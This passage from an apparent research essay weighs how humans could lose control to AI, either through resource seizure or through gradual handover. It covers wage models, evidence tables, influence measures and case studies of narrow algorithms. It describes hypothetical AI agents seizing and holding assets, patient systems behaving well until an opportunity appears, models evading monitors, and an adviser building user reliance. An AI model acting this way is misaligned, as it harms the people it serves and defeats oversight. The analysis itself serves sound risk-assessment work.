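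Some authors dispute the assumption about what machines will be able to do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary if there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed", because someone has to set the direction, check the results and accept liability. On this view, the scarce resource is people who can check machines' work. People could also create a bottleneck deliberately. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on growth, leaves out rules against automating lawyers and judges but names such rules as a possible addition.

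Restrepo's categories concern growth, not control. An economy may be able to grow tenfold without any more judges, which makes their work supplementary. But one judge can order a company to hand over its assets, if the police enforce the order. People who kept only the courts and the police would contribute little to output but could still decide who owned the factories.

### Wages that fall before automation is complete

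Korinek and Suh's model also suggests that most workers could lose their bargaining power while people were still indispensable as a group. In the model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Early automation raises wages because machines make the automated tasks plentiful, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Later, too many workers compete for too few of those tasks.

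The turning point depends on how much capital there is. Measure capital so that one unit does as much work as one person. Workers earn more than machines only while each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, this requires

capital ÷ 0.95 > labour ÷ 0.05, or more than 19 units of capital per worker

In one of their examples, the economy has 10 units of capital per worker and tasks substitute poorly for each other (σ = 0.2). Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do 91 percent, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

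Suppose an economy has 10 units of capital per worker and machines can do 95 percent of tasks. The 11 units of work per person spread evenly over all tasks, so the human-only 5 percent takes up 0.55 units, or 55 percent of workers. The other 45 percent do jobs that machines could also do, and everyone's wage falls to the machine's level. With σ at 0.5, output would fall by about 4.5 percent if half the workforce left, and to zero if everyone did.

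Low wages therefore don't show that an economy could manage without people. A wage reflects what one more worker adds, which may be very little even when the economy would stop without any workers. But workers could use their power to stop the economy only if nearly all of those able to do the remaining tasks refused together, and many of them would be poor.

Korinek and Suh simulate several speeds of automation. If automating everything takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three, when machines still can't do roughly a sixth of tasks under the model's assumptions. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse but begin to recover around year nine, once enough new capital has made labour scarce again. Society could also keep labour scarce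 by reserving jobs such as judge or priest for people, if there were enough of these jobs.

The model supports one part of the case for gradual disempowerment, since it shows how workers could lose their economic leverage before AI could do everything. But it doesn't show AI gaining control. A single household represents everyone in the model and owns all the capital, so it gets richer as its wages collapse. The model therefore doesn't answer Davidson's objection about owners. It also gives little support to the idea that narrow AI would be enough, because although each machine might be narrow, together the machines can do 83 percent of all the tasks in the economy.

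### What a narrow optimiser could direct alone

Handing over a single resource requires much less than general intelligence. A narrow optimiser can direct a resource if using it consists of many similar decisions, software can carry them out, and someone can quickly measure the results. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions product recommendations, trading and logistics as areas where people have already delegated some choices. Four kinds of resource meet these conditions well.

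| Resource | What the optimiser could decide | What it would need others to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Order flow in a market | Which shares to buy and sell, and when | An exchange, a broker and enforceable ownership |
| Prices | What to charge each customer each day | Goods to sell and an owner who accepts the prices |
| Attention | Which posts or videos each person sees | Material to show and people who keep looking |
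| Benefit payments | Whom to pay, and whom to investigate or cut off | Tax revenue and an agency with legal authority |

A program can control very large sums without general intelligence. Suppose an agency pays a million households $1,000 a month and lets a program suspend payments to the 2 percent with the highest fraud scores. The program then determines whether 20,000 households get a total of $240 million a year. It doesn't have to understand what rent is, or that the households exist outside its database, because the agency has agreed to act on its decisions.

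Law is different because people can bring almost any kind of dispute to court. A program might apply one benefit rule very well, but a court must handle custody, patents and murder, and sometimes decide whether the rule itself is lawful. A court's rulings also matter only if officials carry them out, and a narrow program has no way to win back officials who begin to ignore it.

Using force raises the same problem. A program might steer a drone or choose patrol routes, but holding a city against resistance requires deciding whom to fight and when to negotiate, keeping everyone supplied, and noticing when the other side changes its methods. Autonomous weapons might not refuse orders the way soldiers and police can, but a person or another system would still have to command them.

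A narrow system can't keep itself running either. The benefits program needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and security updates, each of which depends on a supply chain with its own trades. A program that only scheduled repairs would still need someone to make and fit the parts. The data-centre program that locked out its administrators would stop working when its power supply failed and no technician came.

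Separate narrow systems might each take over part of law, force or maintenance. For example, one could recommend criminal sentences, another could dispatch police, and a third could order parts for power stations. To defend and repair each other without people, they would need something to connect their work and handle problems none of them was built for. That would be the general ability Drexler describes, in a collection of systems instead of a single machine.

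### What narrowness rules out

If AI systems stayed narrow and people did the coordinating, a complete handover would be close to impossible, even if each system was superhuman at its own job. People would still write the laws, command the police, repair the servers and build the new services that a changing world required. AI would not hold this power, though people might use it badly, or a few of them might keep it from everyone else.

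Even if a rule required every individual system to be narrow, companies could connect permitted systems until the collection was general. Regulators would have to look at what the connected systems could do together and who was choosing their goals.

An AI's narrowness would not protect individual resources either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain of "weak links". Growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the links, which delays the gains from AI, but damage to a single link can be very costly. Jones has in mind someone using AI to attack the financial system, but dependence on one narrow program could create a similar weakness without an attacker. If a benefits agency relied on such a program and had dismissed its caseworkers and lost its old records, switching the program off might leave a million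 households without money for months. The government might therefore leave it running, even though it would still control the courts, the police and the electricity supply.

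## What evidence each route would need

A government that leaves a benefits program running may be satisfied with it, or it may want to stop the program but consider the consequences too serious. The payments look the same either way. To tell these situations apart, we would need to see what happens when officials dislike a decision and try to overrule it.

Both routes involve several steps, and evidence for one step does little to establish the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own support. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over lesser events and miss real early warnings. Dividing each route into claims that people can check separately should make both mistakes less likely.

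### The claims behind a seizure

To seize a resource, an AI system must be able to gain and hold it, and have some tendency to try. It also needs access to the resource at a time when an attempt could work. Finally, it must succeed despite whatever people and other AI systems do in response.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Often mistaken for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can gain and hold resources | In a realistic copy of a bank's network, an agent takes over an account and keeps it for weeks while staff try to recover it | Agents with good tools and strong encouragement lose the account at the first countermeasure | A high score on a hacking test |
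| It tends to try | Agents take access they don't need during ordinary work, across many tasks and wordings | Agents ignore easy chances that they have no reason to think anyone is watching | One agent breaks a rule in a test that left it no other way to finish the task |
| It has an opportunity | Working agents hold credentials that would let them move assets or lock people out | Large payments need approval through a system the agent can't reach | Millions of people use the same AI model |
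| It succeeds against a response | People notice, try to take the resource back and fail | People shut the agent out and recover the resource at modest cost | An agent does damage while nobody is trying to stop it |

*SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings. Loss of control requires strong capabilities as well as a propensity to use them. A single unsanctioned act doesn't by itself show those capabilities, just as a bank clerk who takes $50 from the till has shown a tendency and an opportunity to steal, but not the ability to take over the bank.

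Some invented numbers show how much one finding should matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the pension fund's agent could take and hold the assets. If it could, there is a 20 percent chance that it would tend to try, then a 50 percent chance that it would get an opportunity, and a 10 percent chance that it would beat the response. The chance of a seizure is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

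If a test then proved that the agent would try, the total would rise fivefold to 2.5 percent. The trustees should take that increase seriously, but a seizure would still be unlikely. The chance of a seizure somewhere also grows with the number of funds that run such agents. If a hundred funds each faced an independent 0.5 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose its assets would be about 39 percent.

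Researchers can't set an agreed threshold for testing the first claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to bring about loss of control, and at what level. A threshold is easier to set for a specific resource. For instance, we could ask whether an agent can keep control of one fund's assets for a month while the fund's trustees and bank try to recover them.

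The tests also can't be fully realistic, because no responsible researcher would let a dangerous agent try to keep a real bank's money. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may make strong evidence for the most dangerous properties impossible to get, even if the capability exists. The lack of a fully realistic demonstration is therefore only weak evidence against the first claim. But the published studies are a biased sample. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they point out that striking positive results attract more attention than null results.

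### The claims behind a handover

A harmful handover also requires four things. People must delegate more to AI. The AI's decisions must be binding in practice, even if someone has the formal authority to overrule them. The results must drift from what people want. Attempts to reverse the arrangement must fail, or people who want to reverse it must never try.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Often mistaken for evidence |
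|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation grows | AI systems make more kinds of decision, about larger sums, with fewer reviews | Organisations stop expanding the systems' authority or take tasks back | More people use AI for work that they check and could do themselves |
| Decisions bind in practice | Officials see good reason to overrule the system but let its decision stand | Officials regularly overrule it, and their decision takes effect | Officials nearly always agree with the system |
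| Results drift from what people want | People who understand the results object to them, and the gap widens over several years | Independent reviews find that the results still match what people want | The system makes a bad decision that human staff made just as often |
| Reversal fails or nobody attempts it | People try to go back and give up, or say they would like to but could not bear the cost | An organisation removes the system and carries on at a cost it accepts | A satisfied owner leaves the system running |

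People can delegate extensively and still keep full control, as with the narrow trader that the trustees could dismiss with one instruction. They can even lose a skill without being disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Under its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values.

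High rates of agreement are hard to interpret. If trustees approve 99 of every 100 recommendations, the program may be very good, or the trustees may have stopped reading. An auditor could find out by adding 50 deliberately bad recommendations. If the trustees approve 45 of them, the program is effectively making the decisions, but if they reject 45, their approval of the other recommendations is evidence that those are good.

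Drift is harder to measure, because people disagree about what they want and may change their minds after years of using a system. It also affects whether anyone tests the last claim, that the handover is irrevocable. As long as the results are good, nobody has much reason to try reversing it, so it could already be irrevocable without anyone finding out.

A failed attempt to regain control doesn't prove that the loss is permanent because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, no finite period without recovery can establish permanence. But the narrower question of whether control is revocable doesn't require proof of permanence. If the trustees try for two years to rebuild a human team and then give up because of the cost, the program has control for now, even if later trustees might succeed.

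### What one withdrawn algorithm shows

Suppose a public agency's algorithm harms people, newspapers report the harm, and the agency withdraws the algorithm within days. This is some evidence that people still control the algorithms their agencies rely on. The evidence is stronger if a quick withdrawal would be unlikely without that control.

The following numbers are only illustrative. If people still hold control, a withdrawal within days is 90 percent likely. If they have lost control of most such algorithms, it is 30 percent likely, since some algorithms will still be easy to drop. The observation is therefore three times as likely if people hold control:

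0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3

Someone who began with even odds should now put the odds that people hold control at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The chance of the algorithm staying in use was 10 percent if people hold control and 70 percent if they don't, so if it had stayed, the odds would have been 7 to 1 that they don't. With these numbers, an algorithm surviving a scandal is stronger evidence against human control than an algorithm being withdrawn is for it.

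Five withdrawals give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, only if each case is a separate test. Suppose all five algorithms did similar work in similar agencies, where the staff still had the old paper forms. If one was easy to drop, the others were too. In the extreme case, either all five get withdrawn or none do. Five withdrawals are then 90 percent likely if people hold control and 30 percent likely if they do not, the same as for a single withdrawal, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. Real cases would fall between 3 to 1 and 243 to 1.

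How the cases came to light also matters. Suppose agencies withdraw 90 of 100 harmful algorithms if people hold control, but only 30 if people don't. Suppose also that researchers hear about every withdrawal, because withdrawals make news, but about only one in ten of the algorithms that stay in use.

| | Withdrawn cases researchers hear about | Surviving cases they hear about | Share withdrawn |
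|---|---|---|---|
| People hold control | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| People do not hold control | 30 | 7 | 81.1% |

A withdrawn case is now only 1.22 times as likely if people hold control as if they don't. Five independent cases would together give odds of only 2.7 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single case chosen at random. If the five were similar, they would hardly change the odds.

We should give less weight to the best-known historical cases of narrow algorithms, for both reasons. A better sample would start from a complete register of the algorithms an agency uses, drawn up before anyone knew which of them would cause trouble. Even then, the result would apply only to that kind of algorithm and agency, and we would need a further argument to extend it to general-purpose AI.

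### A sudden surprise or a long, ambiguous record

A seizure of resources may give little warning before it succeeds. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can fully observe loss of control only after they can no longer reliably contain the system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the military coup in Chile in September 1973. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44 percent of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36 percent in 1970, so anyone judging by election results would have thought the government was secure. But there was a warning in June 1973, when a tank regiment tried to overthrow Allende and failed. The example therefore gives some support to the idea that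 failed attempts may come before a successful one.

An AI system's good behaviour has the same problem as evidence that Allende's election results have, because a system waiting for a better chance would behave just as well as a harmless one. If a year of good behaviour is 99 percent likely from either system, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. It does count against a third possibility, a system that tries to take control whenever it sees even a small chance. To detect a patient system, people would have to test its abilities, offer it opportunities that look real, and check what access it already has.

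A handover would produce years of records, but they would be hard to interpret. Suppose that over ten years the pension fund's returns rise, the trustees' reviews fall from 200 a year to 12, and the number of analysts falls from 30 to 2. The trustees may have learned that most reviews were unnecessary, or they may have lost the ability to do them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that economic growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of influence in this way.

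*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, with methods similar to time-series forecasting, to catch the change earlier. This could show that reviews were disappearing, but the record would have to include attempts to restore them to show whether anyone still had the power to do so.

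Trends can also mislead in the other direction if the record leaves out opposition. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for ignoring opposition. A good record would include strikes, lawsuits, cancelled contracts and bans. Ten years without opposition, when people liked the results, are poor evidence of what they would do once they objected.

### Measuring human influence

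The economic measures that *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes include AI's share of output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests tracking how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, it suggests measuring how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how much democratic processes still affect outcomes.

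Most of these indicators measure delegation, the first of the four claims. An AI that spends $1 billion a year unsupervised on electricity and routine supplies, under a contract the company's board could cancel tomorrow, may be easier to remove than one that spends $10 million a year on a system nobody else can operate. Legislation is also an imperfect guide, since tax laws were hard to understand long before AI could draft them.

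*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that many of the systems it proposes to measure have no external reference point. It also leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the critical thresholds lie. Until researchers answer these questions, they can't tell whether a measure that has risen has risen too far.

Other proposals start from what people can achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats a person's power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. By this measure, members of a pension fund would lose power if they grew richer but had fewer choices. However, the paper did not investigate people's ability to influence one another, and influencing others is much of what voters, unions and boards of directors do.

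Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a more exact definition for one person and an AI adviser that can only talk. The person's power is the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. It depends on ε, the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice, which changes after each message:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In Oberman's simplest example, the adviser earns more approval from the user as reliance grows. With η at 0.01, no fading and a fairly patient adviser, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop. By then, the user follows the advice about 47 percent of the time, and the result the user can guarantee has fallen by the same percentage.

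No single message raises reliance by more than one percentage point. Oberman also shows that one natural safety check would never catch the problem. The check requires that no answer shift behaviour by more than the adviser's current influence, but every answer passes automatically, even as that influence grows. This illustrates why inspecting decisions one at a time could miss a handover.

The model leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills through disuse, and it covers one relationship rather than a whole society. It would also be difficult to use on real people, because estimating ε requires knowing what someone would have done without the advice.

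*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases seemed to become more common over time in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, but this may partly reflect changes in who submitted ratings. The study mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.

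These measures may also give conflicting results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as existing at several scales, from one person's life to humanity as a whole. An assistant could help each of a million people get more of what they want while making it harder for them to change anything together, and a single index of human influence would hide this.

### Modelling the paths

Models of how harm could unfold are also at an early stage. Chin maps each of six risks as a path from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. The sudden path goes from a superintelligent AI to bioweapons and drones, and then human extinction. The gradual path goes from widespread use of capable AI to lost jobs, and then people who can't afford to live. Such maps help show where to intervene, but Chin presents only one scenario for each risk, takes the sudden one from a work of fiction, and gives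 no probabilities.

Stix and colleagues plot 12 scenarios by severity and how hard they would be to interrupt, using economic impact as a proxy for both. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so their chart is of little use for assessing handovers.

Huang and colleagues come closest to a working model of how AI could seize resources. They score AI models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores, so a model that scores near zero on any of them gets a low product. The product predicts fairly well how often models fail in simulated scenarios, where a failure means completing a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The simulations end there, so they don't test whether a system could keep anything valuable once people responded.

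*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a literature in which researchers argue that standard methods based on component failures or ordinary probabilities don't suit complex systems that include AI. The pension fund's general assistant illustrates the problem, since the trustees lost control of most decisions without any component failing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends estimating narrower probabilities: that people detect dangerous behaviour in time, that they then stop it, and that they recover from the disruption if they fail to stop it. Suppose the trustees detected 80 percent of seizures in time and stopped 70 percent of those. They would stop 56 percent of all seizures. If they recovered from 90 percent of the rest, about 4 percent of all seizures would cause lasting loss.

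Drills and small incidents could provide such numbers for a single fund, but they wouldn't show what would happen if every fund failed in the same week. One fund can recover by hiring analysts from its rivals, but if all of them needed analysts at once, there might not be enough.

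## What happened when narrow algorithms were given control

Companies and governments have let narrow software direct real money and attention for decades, so some evidence about such handovers already exists outside tests and drills. In five cases, the results were troubling enough that regulators, courts or researchers studied them in detail. None of the programs came close to general intelligence, and one applied a rule simple enough to work out with a calculator.

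Two of the failures ended within an hour. The other three systems ran for years, and two of them are still running in some form.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company gave the job to a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of all trading in the previous minute. The program did this "without regard to price or time", according to the official report by the two US market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

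The program therefore set how many contracts to sell each minute. It followed a target and did not optimise anything, since it never compared possible outcomes. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, rising to 3,600 if the market traded 40,000. When fast traders buy contracts and resell them moments later, trading volume rises even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts, so a program like this one sells faster.

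Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts. If it kept to its target of 9% of trading volume, about 390,000 contracts changed hands in those 13 minutes. Few of the buyers meant to keep what they bought. Using records of every E-mini transaction over four days, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. High-frequency traders, the most active of this group, traded in the same pattern as on the three days before, so the crash apparently did not require any of their programs to malfunction.

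By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. It activates when a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it.

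Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny because dealers had entered placeholder offers they never expected anyone to accept. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Nobody stopped the selling program. It kept selling until about 2:51, after prices had begun to rise, and completed its order. The fund's traders could presumably have cancelled it at any time. A simple rule interrupted the crash by halting trading for everyone at once.

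Regulators responded with more rules of the same kind. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog that reprints part of the official findings, describes a five-minute halt in any share whose price moves 10 percent within five minutes. The halt applied to S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and to a wider group from September. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, describes a later mechanism that prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. It also says that dealers must now keep their offers reasonably close to the market price.

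### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and chooses where to send them. The router kept sending orders after it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted.

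The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firm, traces the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
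3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending orders.

The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others. In 37 of these companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume, and the share price moved by more than 10 percent.

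Knight's staff had the authority and a strong reason to stop the router, but they did not know what was wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that identified the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Then the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

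Knight had no written procedure for handling such an incident, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Each minute of delay cost the firm about $10 million. The case fits almost exactly Wiener's warning that people need to know in time that they should stop a machine.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July. The SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. A rule had required such controls since November 2010, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the firm complied.

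After these failures, people removed Power Peg and added safeguards to the market, but they kept delegating trading to software. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of how well the stock market works in normal conditions, although some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government began using an automated method to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported with tax office records to determine who appeared to owe money and how much.

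The method, called income averaging, spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, although Australian benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that this amounts to assuming that people on benefits have stable earnings all year. The assumption is wrong for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

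For example, a student might work for half the tax year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In the other 13 fortnights she studies, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she reported no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the calculation gives an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in total, even though she owes nothing.

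Robodebt did not optimise for anything or learn from results, so it could not have discovered a way of extracting money that its designers had missed. The people who ran it did have a target, since the responsible minister had put the scheme forward as a budget measure.

Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not all of them paid, but according to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry.

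Ministers or the department could have ended the scheme at any time, and they had plenty of warning. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. That claim comes from a government describing its political opponents, but the inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful.

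The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in late 2019. At about the same time, the department stopped treating averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt, and the scheme ended by 2020. That year the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission and whose preface appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She had expected to find out how this method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

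### RealPage and the price of flats

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its newest product predicts how likely someone is to apply for a flat and how likely a tenant is to renew, and turns these predictions into a price meant to increase the landlord's revenue. PolicyRisk's *DOJ Settles with RealPage* notes that the US government's lawsuit accused RealPage of controlling at least 80 percent of the market for such software in ordinary rental buildings.

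The dispute is about the software's use of competitors' data. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement of that lawsuit, describes how the software drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and estimates of how many flats would be empty. Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats listed at $2,000 a month. Without knowing whether rivals are finding tenants at that price, the landlord might try $1,900. If the software has data showing that nearby buildings are signing leases at $2,000, it can recommend keeping the rent there. When the landlords of those buildings all use the same software, none of them has much reason to cut rents first.

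The department also alleged that RealPage had added rules, called "guardrails", which overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents higher. Part of the alleged harm therefore came from rules people wrote rather than from anything an optimiser discovered.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, although the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) alleges that RealPage used several strategies to get them to accept recommendations automatically. Landlords had little reason to resist if the software raised their income, and the renters who did have a reason had no say over the software.

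The news outlet ProPublica exposed the practice in 2022. The first class-action suits followed within months, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024. Its settlement with RealPage, announced in November 2025, changes the product in several ways:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
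- The company can't stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and each landlord must set the conditions for accepting prices automatically.
- Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

Under this deal, RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The court approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could mostly carry on as before. That may go too far, since the limits on live data address the main complaint, but RealPage still recommends rents.

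The renters' suit ended in October 2026, when another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who paid rent in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the software raised rents, or by how much. The sum is what both sides accepted to avoid a trial, so it is a poor estimate of any harm.

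Other cases continue. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss a suit against the company by Illinois and other states. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in a separate suit by Washington, DC.

### What feeds do to their users

A social media feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. It typically predicts how likely the user is to click, reply or keep reading, and puts the posts that score highest near the top. These predictions serve as a proxy for both what users value and what the company earns, since people who stay longer see more advertisements.

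Researchers can measure the effects of a feed better than those of most narrow systems because they can randomly assign users to different feeds. Independent academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the best-known experiments together around the 2020 US election.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment covered more than 20,000 users on each platform and lasted three months. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not change detectably.

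Related experiments gave similar results. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two. In one, researchers showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and in the other, fewer reshared posts. Neither change affected users' attitudes. Garcia (2023) argues in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by adjusting the feed.

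A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part. Some had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

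Switching on X's feed algorithm made users' political opinions more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues report that users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Giglietto, in notes on *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, gives the first effect as 0.12 of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

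Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following those accounts after it was off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm still affected what these users saw.

This may reconcile the two sets of results. The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had used algorithmic feeds for years. Scimex, a science news service, notes in *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* that these experiments could not show whether earlier exposure had already shaped users' views. But the two sets of results also come from different platforms and years, so the X result might not have appeared on Facebook even if researchers had been able to switch the algorithm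 on for new users.

A third kind of experiment keeps the algorithm but changes its output. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days, so that some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the experiment was short and left most of the feed unchanged.

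All of these experiments changed the feed for a few thousand users while everyone else's stayed the same, so they can't measure what happens when politicians and newspapers change what they write because they expect an algorithm to decide who reads it. That effect could be larger than any of the effects above, or close to zero.

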